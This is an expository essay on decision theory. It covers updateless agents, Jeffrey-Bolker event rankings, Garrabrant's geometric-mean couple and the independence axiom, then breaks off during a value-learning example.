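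In the calculator problem, this rule gives the same command as scoring from the prior. Omega asks about another branch, so the agent should use its beliefs from just before the display appeared. It then thought Q was equally likely to be even or odd and considered the calculator 99 per cent reliable, so it would have wanted "odd" on the sheets where the calculator showed "odd". If the agent had checked Q by hand before the display appeared and got "even", it would already have known the result, so it should command "even".

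*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* also explains why the agent shouldn't use its counterpart's beliefs. The counterpart is not in the agent's past, so it could not have committed the agent to anything. And there may be no objective answer to what the agent would believe if a mathematical fact were different. Using the beliefs the agent had just before it saw the display avoids both problems.

The agent doesn't have to trace every influence to act on this rule. It might believe from experience that refusing to reveal secrets generally benefits it, without knowing exactly which situations improve as a result. Diffractor describes expected utility as a "complexity shield" because the agent can use one estimate of an action's benefit in place of all these separate effects. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations in sequence, the agent has to track roughly two thousand numbers instead of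 roughly two million. It still needs good estimates, and Diffractor could not get them by plugging a logical inductor directly into the algorithm.

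## Two roads and two possible worlds: theories that rank every event

In the problems so far, an updateless agent has compared observational events only when the problem required it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that includes this comparison from the start. In their theory, preference is a ranking of events, so "I take the left road", "it is raining" and "I see clouds" all appear in the same ranking.

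Demski has a simple example that shows what such a ranking contains. A traveller has to take a left or a right road without knowing which of two places it is in. In Left World, the left road leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right road leads to badlands full of bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right road leads to a fairly pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left road leads to a swamp, worth −0.5. The traveller thinks that Left World and Right World are equally likely and, strangely, that it is equally likely to take either road. (Left World and Right World are events in the sense used here, because each contains one world for each road.)

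The left road has an expected utility of 0.25 and the right road −0.25, so the traveller should go left. The same formula gives Left World and Right World a value of 0 each, so learning that the traveller is in one is no better or worse news than learning that the traveller is in the other.

Suppose the weather is better in Left World, which adds 2 to the utility of both roads there. Left World is then worth 2 and Right World is still worth 0, so the two worlds are no longer tied. The utility of the left road rises to 1.25 and that of the right road to 0.75, so the traveller still prefers left by the same margin. The better weather adds 1 to each road because the chance of being in Left World is the same whichever road the traveller takes. The weather could change the choice only if the road affected that chance, as the policy affected the chance of a full box in transparent Newcomb.

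The comparison between Left World and Right World also depends on the traveller's probability of going left, which doesn't affect the choice of road. If that probability is 90 per cent in the original example, Left World is worth 0.8 and Right World −0.4, but the roads are still worth 0.25 and −0.25. Demski says the traveller's probabilities for its own actions could be anything here without changing the decision.

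### How the Jeffrey-Bolker theory works

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory by contrast with Savage's. Savage separates acts, states and consequences, and his agent has preferences over acts. Jeffrey has only propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which are sets of possible worlds. The swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. Bolker assumes that every event can be split further in this way. His theory therefore has no consequences whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs, and no event that contains just one world. (Strictly, each of the traveller's four worlds would have to divide further, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

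The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. Under the averaging axiom, if two events can't both happen, "one or the other" lies between them in the ranking. For the traveller, "left or right" is worth 0, between 0.25 and −0.25. The averaging axiom is much weaker than the independence axiom because events keep their own probabilities when the agent combines them, so the agent never has to consider a mixture at arbitrary odds.

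The impartiality axiom concerns a test that uses the agent's ranking to tell whether two equally desirable events are equally probable. Suppose events A and B are both worth 0, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A third event, C, is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.1, and no two of the three can happen together. "A or C" then averages one third, while "B or C" averages one half, because A is more probable than B and so lowers the average more. If the two combinations had been equally desirable, A and B would have been equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third event is used, provided that event isn't exactly as desirable as A and B. Broome is dissatisfied that explaining the axiom requires assuming expected utility, which the axiom is supposed to help derive, but he thinks Savage's corresponding postulate has the same fault.

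Bolker proved that for any ranking that satisfies these axioms, there are a probability measure and a second measure whose ratio puts the events in the same order. This ratio plays the role of expected utility.

### Nesov's pair of measures

In 2009, Nesov reached a similar form from the ordinary formula. For each world x, let q(x) = p(x)u(x), and let Q(A) be the sum of q(x) over the worlds in A. Then

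EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A).

Nesov adds a constant to make every utility positive and then rescales so that q adds up to 1. Q is then a probability measure as well, and the agent can condition it on an observation B in the same way as P. Since Q(A | B) is Q(A and B) divided by Q(B), we have

Q(A | B) / P(A | B) = EU(A and B) / EU(B).

EU(B) is the same for every action the agent might take after observing B, so dividing by it doesn't change which action is best.

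However, the division removes the comparison between observational events. In the version with better weather in Left World, adding 1 to every utility and halving the result makes the left and right roads worth 2 and 1 in Left World, and 0.25 and 0.75 in Right World. Left World itself is worth 1.5 and Right World 0.5. If the traveller learns that it is in Left World and conditions both measures, the roads are worth about 1.33 and 0.67. In Right World, they would be worth 0.5 and 1.5. The traveller takes the better road in each world, but each world is itself worth 1 after conditioning, because Q(B | B) / P(B | B) equals 1 for any B. An agent that keeps to its prior still has the comparison, whether or not it has any use for it.

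Updateful and updateless agents can use different parts of the same ranking. After observing o, an updateful agent compares events of the form "o happens and I do a", while an updateless agent compares events of the form "I follow policy π". The policy events need a prior probability for each policy, which Dai's formalism does without. The ranking also includes the event "o happens", but neither agent needs to know its rank. In another discussion, Nesov described observation as choosing which events to work with, while the prior never changes.

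### Trading probability for utility

Demski, who credits the idea to Garrabrant, draws each event as an arrow on a graph, with P as its horizontal part and Q as its vertical part. The event's expected utility is the arrow's slope. If two events don't overlap, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The agent prefers events whose arrows have higher slopes, so rotating all the arrows by the same angle preserves the order as long as no arrow reaches the vertical. But the rotation changes each arrow's horizontal and vertical parts, and so changes the event's probability and utility.

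A counterclockwise turn of 30 degrees gives

P′ = P cos 30° − Q sin 30°, and Q′ = P sin 30° + Q cos 30°.

For the traveller's original problem, this produces the following figures, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

| Place and road | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left road | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
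| Left World, right road | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left road | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right road | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

The left road is now worth about 0.97 and the right road about 0.29. Left World and Right World still tie, at about 0.58. Every other event also keeps its place in the ranking, but the traveller's beliefs look odd. Before the turn, the road it took was no evidence of which world it was in. Now, taking the left road makes Right World about 75 per cent likely, and taking the right road makes Left World about 69 per cent likely. The gap in value between the roads has grown to compensate, from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. (Demski gives the last figure as 0.9, which appears to be a slip.) He admits that he has no good intuitive explanation of what such a traveller is thinking.

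Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome presents it, describes all the changes that leave the ranking alone. They replace each expected utility U with

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d),

where ad − bc is positive and cU + d is positive for every event. The event's probability is multiplied by cU + d. When c is 0, this is the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility. Otherwise, probabilities change too. The traveller's utilities run from −1 to 1, so a turn has to stop short of 45 degrees in either direction, since at 45 degrees one of the four worlds would have probability zero. If utility has no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0 and the ranking fixes the probabilities.

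Samet and Schmeidler, who note that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested this structure to Jeffrey, describe the trade as one between optimism and contentment. Their numbers fit an example in which Eve has submitted a paper that the journal may reject, send back for revision or accept. She gives each result a probability of one third and values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. A more optimistic Eve gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and values them at 0, 0.75 and 1. This second Eve thinks acceptance is more likely and would be more content with a revision. If the two Eves agree about how likely everything else is given each result, an event worth U to the first is worth 3U/(1 + 2U) to the second. This value rises with U, so they rank all events alike.

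An observer who knows only the ranking therefore can't tell which Eve submitted the paper. The ranking does determine some facts about probability, though. Two equally desirable events have the same value of cU + d, so their relative probability can't change, which is why Left World and Right World remained equally likely in the table. Samet and Schmeidler recover a single probability function, and utilities up to the usual choice of zero and unit, by considering rankings for many different acts and requiring them to fit together.

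Karni's trade in the medical example was different, because it kept the order of the policies but reversed which test result was better news. A Jeffrey-Bolker agent couldn't make that trade, because its preferences also rank the two results.

Rotation is not harmless for every kind of agent. Suppose the traveller can also take a footpath worth 0.3 in both places, and considers itself equally likely to take any of the three routes. The footpath is worth more than the left road both before rotation (0.3 against 0.25) and after it (1.06 against 0.97). But a causal agent doesn't treat its choice of road as evidence about where it is. If it took the rotated figures literally, it would give Left World and Right World a probability of one half each, value the left road at about 1.90 and prefer it to the footpath. Probability and utility are interchangeable in this way only if the agent ranks actions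 by conditional expected utility.

### Good news and good choices

Samet and Schmeidler suggest two ways of understanding the claim that one event is more desirable than another. The agent might be happier to learn that the first had happened, or it might choose the first if given the choice. For example, Eve may hope that a lenient editor handles her paper, although she cares who the editor is only because it affects the result.

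The two readings can assign different values to the same event. Suppose a guide can put the traveller in Left World or Right World and will say which it is. The traveller can then pick the better road, so Left World is worth 1 and Right World 0.5, even though both were worth 0 as news. Samet and Schmeidler's model avoids this difference by fixing the agent's act first. In their example, Eve has already submitted her paper when they ask what she hopes for.

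Broome makes a related distinction between decision and valuation. You and a twin who thinks very much like you each choose to act nicely or nastily. If both of you are nice, you get 5 each, and if both are nasty, you get 1 each. If only one is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you have a 90 per cent chance of acting alike whichever way you act, acting nicely has a conditional expected utility of 4.5, compared with 1.6 for acting nastily. Broome thinks you ought to act nastily, because you get more that way whatever your twin does. But he also thinks it would be better for you, in a natural sense, if you acted nicely, and that you would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to. He therefore defends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory as an account of value, whatever its faults as an account of choice. An updateless agent that regards its twin as running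 the same algorithm would reject his advice to act nastily, but it could accept his valuation.

If the theory is about value, the comparisons the traveller never uses are less surprising. People ask whether one piece of news is better than another, and Broome points out that a government may need to work out how good various prospects are for its citizens long before it has a decision to make.

### The case for ranking everything

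With a single ranking, the agent also doesn't have to sort events into options and observations in advance. If it gains a new power, such as influence over the weather, it can already compare the events involved. The ranking includes every event, but the agent still has to look up the right one. The traveller with a guide needs the value of "the guide puts me in Left World and tells me", which differs from the value of "I am in Left World". Likewise, a negative test result was good news for the patient, but bribing the laboratory to produce one was a mistake.

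*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes a different case, which treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. It argues that a theory should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including "I will take the left road", and leave out anything the agent considers impossible. Savage's theory does poorly on both counts because it keeps acts separate from states and requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states, such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. A Jeffrey-Bolker agent ranks its own actions alongside other events and can ignore such combinations.

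Leaving out impossible events also causes problems. The averaging axiom rules out events of probability zero, so a traveller who is certain to go left can't rank going right. A commenter on the essay worried about counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb, and asked whether such an agent would get at most $1,000 the first time it faced transparent Newcomb and only then learn to do better. For counterfactual mugging, the answer depends on when the agent forms its ranking. Once it has seen tails, heads is impossible and drops out of the ranking. If the agent ranks events from its prior instead, heads still has a probability of one half, and the agent can rank "I would pay on tails" like any other event.

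Demski has a psychological argument for starting with events. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function over complete worlds, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. This seems right about people, who can compare a swim with a walk without describing a complete world. A reviewer of the post found the case weak, partly because it didn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how the agent revises their desirability after an observation. Nesov's rule for conditioning covers the revision for an agent that already has both measures, but it doesn't specify the language.

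### Preferences over what the agent controls

Demski concedes that it might be a little absurd to require a preference between any two events. The traveller would need a view on whether "I go left or it snows on Tuesday" is better than "I am in Right World and have a cold". A commenter under Nesov's post objected similarly that not every set of worlds corresponds to an action the agent could take, and that the two measures contain no information about which ones do. Nesov went further, replying that if an agent can pick the best strategy, it doesn't matter how it ranks anything else, including actions it could take but won't. By that standard, the agent can choose without most of the ranking, including where it places most observational events.

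Demski would like to connect the approach with complete-class theorems, which require preferences only over things the agent can control. His *Complete Class* explains these theorems using an agent that knows what each action would lead to in each possible state and has preferences among actions within each state. The agent rejects an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. With finitely many states, observations and actions, the remaining options are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some set of positive weights on the states.

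Much of this argument depends on letting the agent choose at random. Suppose there are two states, and the first action yields 2 and 2 in them, the second 1 and 10, and the third 10 and 1. No action beats another in both states. But tossing a fair coin to decide between the last two gives an average of 5.5 in each state, so the agent should reject the first. The first action also never has the highest weighted average, whatever weights the agent puts on the states.

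For the traveller, the left road yields a utility of 1 in Left World and −0.5 in Right World, while the right road yields −1 and 0.5. Neither road is better in both worlds, so the theorem permits either. Going left is best if the weight on Left World is more than 1/3. The traveller needs no probability for its own choice of road and no preference between the two worlds. Better weather in Left World doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to both roads there. Multiplying the utilities in Left World by 10 lowers the threshold for going left to 1/21. The weights therefore act as the exchange rate that the insurance contract and counterfactual mugging required, but they don't measure how good either world is overall.

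This approach seems to leave out the comparison transparent Newcomb needed, between seeing a full large box and an empty one, but we can recover it by treating whole policies as the actions, and "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states. In the "full" variant, when the predictor is right, an agent that always leaves the small box sees a full large box, and one that always takes both sees an empty one. Preferring the first policy in that state means preferring the worlds where the agent sees the full box, but the agent now has this preference because its policy determines which box it sees. The traveller can't choose between Left World and Right World, so it never has to rank them.

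## Alice and Bob choose a city: whether an updateless agent needs a utility function

Every agent so far has ranked its options by some kind of expected utility. Even the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which starts from a ranking of events, arrives at an average. Garrabrant thinks an updateless agent has no good reason to rank its options this way. His example is a married couple choosing where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options.

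Bob might also get a job in California. The couple put the chance of an offer at 80 per cent and expect to hear next week. Bob would like California much better than either city, while Alice would like it about as much as Boston. If the offer comes, they will go. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the worlds where he gets the job.

### How the other branch enters the choice

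Garrabrant calls agents like this couple "geometrically rational". Alice and Bob each have a utility function and work out the expected utility of a plan in the usual way. The couple then combines the two figures with a geometric mean, which for two people with equal weight is the square root of the product. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| City | Bob | Alice | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
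| Atlanta | 1 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Boston | 6 | 2 | 3.46 |
| California | 10 | 2 | 4.47 |

With an 80 per cent chance of California, the two plans compare as follows:

| If no offer comes | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.6 | 4.62 |
| Boston | 9.2 | 2 | 4.29 |

The order changes because a geometric mean depends on the proportion by which each person's utility changes. When Atlanta and Boston are the only options, choosing Atlanta multiplies Alice's utility by 2.5 but divides Bob's by 6. Choosing Atlanta as part of the plan multiplies Alice's expected utility by 1.3 and divides Bob's by only about 1.12.

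This violates the independence axiom, because the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers Atlanta once we mix each with the same 80 per cent chance of California. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) by the expected value of some utility function exactly when its ranking satisfies independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity. So no single utility function over the three cities can produce both of the couple's choices. If they added their utilities instead, they would satisfy the axiom and choose Boston both times.

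The couple's problem meets the two conditions that let the patient solve each branch separately, because what they plan to do without an offer doesn't affect the chance of an offer or what life in California would be like. But they can't value a plan by averaging the values of its branches, because that would give 4.03 for the Atlanta plan and 4.27 for the Boston plan, which ranks them in the wrong order.

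The couple therefore has to consider the California branch to decide what to do if no offer comes. If the chance of an offer were below about 26 per cent, they would choose Boston. At 30 per cent, they would choose Atlanta if California is worth 10 to Bob, but Boston if it is worth only 8. Only the couple's wish to be fair across the branches links them, whereas in transparent Newcomb a predictor did.

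### The money pump

A well-known argument against such preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose the couple starts with the Boston plan and pays a penny to switch to the Atlanta plan, which they prefer. They then learn that no offer is coming. Now that the choice is only between Atlanta and Boston, they pay another penny to switch back, so they have spent two cents to end up with their original plan. If the offer had come, they would have spent one cent and moved to California, as they would have done anyway. In both cases, they would have been better off keeping the Boston plan.

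Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They still count the worlds where Bob is in California, so they are happy for him to give way in this one. They have paid a penny for the plan they wanted and can now carry it out. The second trade works only on a couple who stop counting the California worlds when they learn they aren't in one.

Garrabrant also considers a couple that never compared Atlanta and Boston in advance. They accept the job, the money for it disappears overnight, and they must choose between the cities for the first time. He thinks they might ask what they would have planned if they had thought about it earlier, and move to Atlanta. Like the agent in counterfactual mugging, they have no earlier plan to keep to. Someone who rejects this reasoning in counterfactual mugging can reject it here too, but a money pump doesn't support the objection, because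 this couple made no trade before hearing the news.

The couple want Atlanta both before and after they hear the news. They are a counterexample to one reader's suggestion that an updateless agent must satisfy independence, or its choices would be inconsistent over time.

### Does every argument for expected utility forget a branch?

Garrabrant claims that, as far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. He takes his example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

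In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but reverses this preference when a coin toss halves the chances of both prizes. A switch selects between the two options and starts at the certain $1 million. If the coin lands heads, the person gets nothing, and if it lands tails, they get the selected option. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. The coin lands tails, they update on this, and they pay another penny to move the switch back.

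Garrabrant objects to the updating. Someone who judges the switch from their standpoint before the toss still prefers the $5 million setting after tails, so they leave it there. They lose one penny and get the gamble they wanted.

His claim fits this argument well, but Yudkowsky's essay contains others. In one, a woman starts with eight apples and an orange and, after a series of trades, has five apples and an orange. She is worse off by any standard that values apples, and the example involves no observations. But this argument supports consistent rates of exchange between goods and doesn't involve uncertainty. In another, someone gives heads a probability of 60 per cent and tails 70 per cent, and would therefore trade an apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. This argument involves uncertainty and no updating, but it assumes that the person already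 values gambles by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, which the couple doesn't do.

Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. Demski's account showed that theorems of this kind compare whole rules for responding to observations, so the agent never has to forget a branch. Garrabrant's claim seems too broad here. But the theorem doesn't prove enough for the couple's critics, because the weights it attributes to an agent may differ from one problem to the next.

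We can see this by replacing the geometric mean with a weighted sum in which Alice's utilities count w times as much as Bob's. Atlanta beats Boston if w is above 5/3, both as a straight choice and within the plan. Each of the couple's choices maximises expected utility for some w, such as w = 1 for Boston and w = 2 for the Atlanta plan, but no single value of w fits both.

A 2012 LessWrong defence of independence is a harder test, because its ideal agent chooses once between complete lookup tables, much as an updateless agent does. In its example, Omega offers you a bet on a coin flip that pays $10,000 for correctly calling heads and $100 for correctly calling tails. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away, in which case the bet makes no difference. You would bet on heads if you knew the game was going ahead and wouldn't care if you knew it wasn't, so you should bet on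 heads.

This argument involves no updating, but it assumes that what you should want for a branch is what you would want if you knew that branch was actual. That is sensible when only your own winnings matter, but Alice and Bob can reject this assumption. They would want Boston if California had never been possible, but they don't want Boston for the branch where a likely offer fails to arrive. So Garrabrant is right that the argument at least implies what he says it does.

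### The economists' debate

Economists had already debated this step in the 1980s. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, represented decisions as trees and required behaviour to be consistent in subtrees, meaning that an agent that reaches a later point in a tree must choose as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. He also required that the consequences an agent chooses not depend on the tree's structure. He showed that these requirements imply the independence axiom and a form of the sure-thing principle and, with continuity, expected utility maximisation.

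The couple violates the requirement about subtrees. After the bad news, the remaining part of their tree offers Atlanta or Boston. They choose Atlanta, but would choose Boston if this were the whole problem. Hammond's theorem therefore supports Garrabrant's diagnosis, because it derives independence partly from a rule that makes the agent ignore branches it has left behind. (Hammond has kept working on the argument. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, reports that he regards an article he published in 2022, on avoiding predictably regrettable consequences, as an advance on the original.)

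Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, questioned whether an agent should ignore past risks. He argued that if an agent's preferences violate independence, a risk it bore that didn't materialise has been consumed, but may still be relevant. In a familiar example, a parent has one old car and two children. The parent is indifferent about which child gets the car but would rather toss a coin than pick one. Independence forbids this preference, since a mixture of two equally good gifts can't be better than either. Suppose the coin favours the elder child. A parent who remembers that the younger child had a fair chance gives the elder the car, whereas a parent who ignored the toss would prefer to toss again, and would keep tossing forever.

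Using the geometric mean also leads the couple to favour randomising. If California were not possible, a coin toss between Atlanta and Boston would give each of them an expected utility of 3.5, so the couple would value it at 3.5, slightly more than the 3.46 they assign to Boston.

Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book on dynamic choice, called an agent resolute if it evaluates the whole decision tree at the start, adopts the best plan and then carries it out without re-evaluating it. He contrasted this with sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. A sophisticated Alice and Bob who expect to want Boston after bad news might pay a non-refundable deposit on a house in Atlanta to keep themselves from switching. The deposit works like the contract in counterfactual mugging. A resolute couple would follow the same plan without paying a deposit.

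A common objection to resolute choice is that it requires people to act against their preferences at the moment of choice. This would apply to a couple who longed for Boston but moved to Atlanta out of loyalty to a plan. Garrabrant's couple still prefer Atlanta when the time comes, so they are closer to Machina's account. Another objection is that a resolute agent needs a special moment at which to fix its plan. An updateless agent avoids this by using its prior, though it then has to specify that prior.

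Philosophers and economists have continued to question whether dynamic arguments can establish independence. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's attitude to an uncertain prospect is itself part of what it values, we can't show that its behaviour over time is irrational. This argument would apply to Alice and Bob if they care about each having a fair chance as well as about where they end up.

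Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that an agent need not give up either principle. He says dynamic consistency should concern the contingencies the decision maker plans for, rather than those a theorist selects. Understood this way, it is compatible with both consequentialism and preferences that depart from expected utility. Hill writes about ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the relevant probabilities, so his argument may not apply to a couple that is sure of its 80 per cent.

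### Cases that only appear to violate independence

Counterfactual mugging may look like another violation. A commenter on Garrabrant's argument describes a version in which paying costs $50 if the coin lands on one side, and an agent that would have paid gets $1 million if it lands on the other. Call paying P, not paying N, and the result on the other side M. The agent prefers N to P, since N leaves it $50 richer, yet it prefers an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M.

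As the commenter notices, M depends on the choice. It is $1 million for an agent that pays and nothing for one that refuses. The independence axiom applies only when both options are mixed with the same third prospect, so it doesn't apply here. An agent that maximises expected utility over policies pays, so paying is compatible with the axiom. Alice and Bob's case is different because California is the same prospect in both their plans.

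Wei Dai raised a related problem in 2009, shortly before he proposed updateless decision theory. He noticed that independence seems plausible when the probabilities concern which world is actual, because only one world is actual and what happens in the others seems irrelevant to what you want in this one. But an agent can also be unsure where or when it is within a world, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. Several locations can then be equally real, and events at one can affect what the agent wants at another.

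In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you press C. Dai points out that "I receive vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other person receives. If the consequences instead include what happens to both people, pressing A has the same consequence whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being one or the other no longer affects the decision.

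Under this second description, expected utility over whole worlds still seems to work. If exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to work, pressing A succeeds half the time and pressing C always succeeds. Dai's example is therefore a good reason not to average utilities assigned to separate locations, but it isn't a reason to give up averaging over worlds.

Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. He regarded independence as an approximation that fails for agents that can study their counterfactual counterparts. Dai wondered whether such agents would end up with one set of compromise preferences, which need not take the form of expected utility.

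Alice and Bob's plan resembles such a compromise, because Bob concedes in one branch and gets what he wants in the other. But trade doesn't always violate independence. Garrabrant accepts that if the couple could transfer utility between themselves at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and compensate whoever loses. He chose a decision as big as where to live so that full compensation would be implausible.

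### A utility function that varies with the facts

Another way to keep expected utility maximisation is to let the couple's utilities depend on whether Bob gets the offer. One commenter on Garrabrant's essay proposes a function that roughly follows Bob's preferences if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. (For the case without an offer, the comment gives California the 0.3 that Alice assigns to Atlanta, which appears to be a slip.) An agent maximising the expected value of this function goes to California with the offer and to Atlanta without it. The commenter finds this more natural than preferences that depend on the agent's own probabilities.

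The function reproduces the couple's plan, but it doesn't explain why they have it. If the chance of an offer had been 20 per cent, the couple, with the utilities above, would have chosen Boston if no offer came. The function would still yield Atlanta, because it depends only on whether an offer came. To match the couple's choices in both cases, it would also have to depend on how likely the offer was.

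The 2012 defence of independence allows for this to some extent. Its author argues that although a 50 per cent chance of getting the car is not a property of the world, the fact that the parent assigned that chance is. A parent can therefore care about that fact as part of the outcome. Alice and Bob could likewise say that living in Atlanta after a likely offer fell through is a different outcome from living there after an unlikely offer fell through.

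A 2026 LessWrong essay that compares the independence axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate objects that if we may add anything to the description of an outcome, no pattern of choice can violate the axiom, so it is unfalsifiable. The objection has force when someone uses the axiom to criticise the couple, because they can always escape by redescribing the outcomes, but it has less force if the aim is only to write down a function that an agent could maximise. The commenter's proposal does give the couple such a function for their problem, though they would need a new one or a longer description when the probabilities change.

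Someone might also doubt that a couple can have preferences at all, but Garrabrant asks why Bob can have them if the couple can't. He thinks a single person may sensibly treat different kinds of preferences, such as wishes for adventure and for security, the way the couple treats Alice's and Bob's. A person who gets plenty of one in most possible futures might favour the other in the rest.

### Updateless agents with and without expected utility

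The 2026 essay argues that updateless decision theory and the rejection of independence rest on the same idea of evaluating a plan as a whole. Several readers thought this claim was too strong. One pointed out that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their original plans, so sticking to a plan doesn't show that an agent violates independence. Another argued that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence when we look at its actions one at a time, but can still satisfy it when choosing a policy.

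The essay's main example has a similar difficulty. In it, an investor aims for the highest long-run growth of wealth and therefore bets differently when the gambles change. A reader replied that if wealth grows by multiplication, this investor maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. The investor therefore keeps the same utility function even when the bets change, and so satisfies independence.

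Another reader defended the axiom as simple arithmetic, arguing that a 50 per cent chance of an even gamble between an apple and a banana should count the same as a 25 per cent chance of each. Alice and Bob accept this, because their ranking depends only on the overall probability of each city. But they reject the further requirement that each city's contribution be independent of the rest.

Saying that observations don't matter to utility for an updateless agent could mean that they don't change its utility function, or only that they don't change its ranking of plans. The umbrella agent has a utility function, and seeing clouds doesn't change it. Alice and Bob are also updateless, because learning that no offer is coming doesn't change their ranking of plans, but no fixed utility function over cities has an expected value that gives that ranking. Garrabrant's argument removes one reason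 to expect updateless agents to have such a function, but it doesn't show that they lack one. Dai's original formalism gives the agent one from the start, although he called expected utility a placeholder and said in 2026 that, as far as he knows, the problem it stands in for is still open.

An updateless agent can choose without a utility function. Garrabrant suggests giving it a complete ranking of lotteries, which need not satisfy the independence axiom. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, and the agent follows the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. People expect systems that can inspect and modify themselves to acquire utility functions. Garrabrant adds that, for much the same reasons, these systems might become updateless, and so might never acquire a utility function.

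### Only one decision

Nesov has a separate argument against requiring expected utility that doesn't depend on money pumps. Coherence is a relation between decisions. The independence axiom, for example, relates an agent's choice from one set of options to its choice from another. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so there is no other decision for that one to be coherent with. To test the agent's coherence, we would have to forbid most of its policies after its preferences were settled and ask which of the rest it would choose. That would amount to asking how it would act if it updated on the restriction.

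An observer who sees the couple adopt the Atlanta plan can explain it as the choice of an expected utility maximiser that counts Alice's utilities twice. The violation appears only when we also consider what they would have chosen if California had never been possible, and they don't face that problem.

Garrabrant agrees that this makes it odd to formalise updateless choice as expected utility maximisation. Nesov still thinks any decision theory needs some kind of coherence, even if we don't yet know what kind. In his view, expected utility theory relies on unwarranted updating and updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence, so both are incomplete and neither is grounds for rejecting the other.

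His caution seems right, because an agent that makes only one decision is an idealisation. According to the 2012 defence of independence, a perfect reasoner could choose a single lookup table covering every situation it might meet, but a limited one can't write that table out, so it needs general principles to apply to one problem after another. Diffractor's unplanned observations create the same need. An agent that works out its policy in pieces makes many decisions, and they can conflict.

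However, a general principle doesn't have to satisfy independence. Alice and Bob's geometric mean ranks any set of cities at any probability of an offer, and gives the same answer before and after the news. A couple that added their utilities would also be following a general principle, and could plan for each branch separately. But Alice and Bob have to consider how Bob would have fared in California even when they are choosing a house in Atlanta.

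## Rainbows or puppies: observations about what is worth wanting

Alice and Bob know what they want and are waiting only for news about a job. But an agent can also be unsure what is worth wanting and expect to find out. In that case, an observation seems to bear directly on utility, and it is hard to see how an agent that never updates could learn from it.

To illustrate the problem, Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a machine that has to learn human values because people can't write them down for it. Its designers have narrowed these values to two possibilities, rainbows and puppies, which they think are equally likely. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If humans value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to maximise, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. Within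 three seconds of starting up, the machine can see which one humans value, so it is in either a rainbow branch or a puppy branch.

### Putting the uncertainty into the prior

The standard updateless treatment turns this into uncertainty about a fact. What humans value differs from world to world, so the prior can assign probabilities to it, as it does to the weather. A single utility function then scores each world by its rainbows or its puppies, depending on which humans value in that world.

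*Moral uncertainty*, an article about AI agents with uncertain utility functions, gives the example of an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Oswald shot President Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent therefore has a reason to study history. Suppose the two are equally likely and a pie is worth 9 either way. Without evidence, cake and pie both have an expected utility of 9. If the agent can find out what happened, it can choose cake when cake is worth 10 and pie otherwise, which raises its expected utility to 9.5. The article adds that the uncertainty only functions as uncertainty if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

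Demski's machine has four policies:

- make what humans value in each branch: 95
- always make rainbows: 50
- always make puppies: 45
- make the opposite of what humans value: 0

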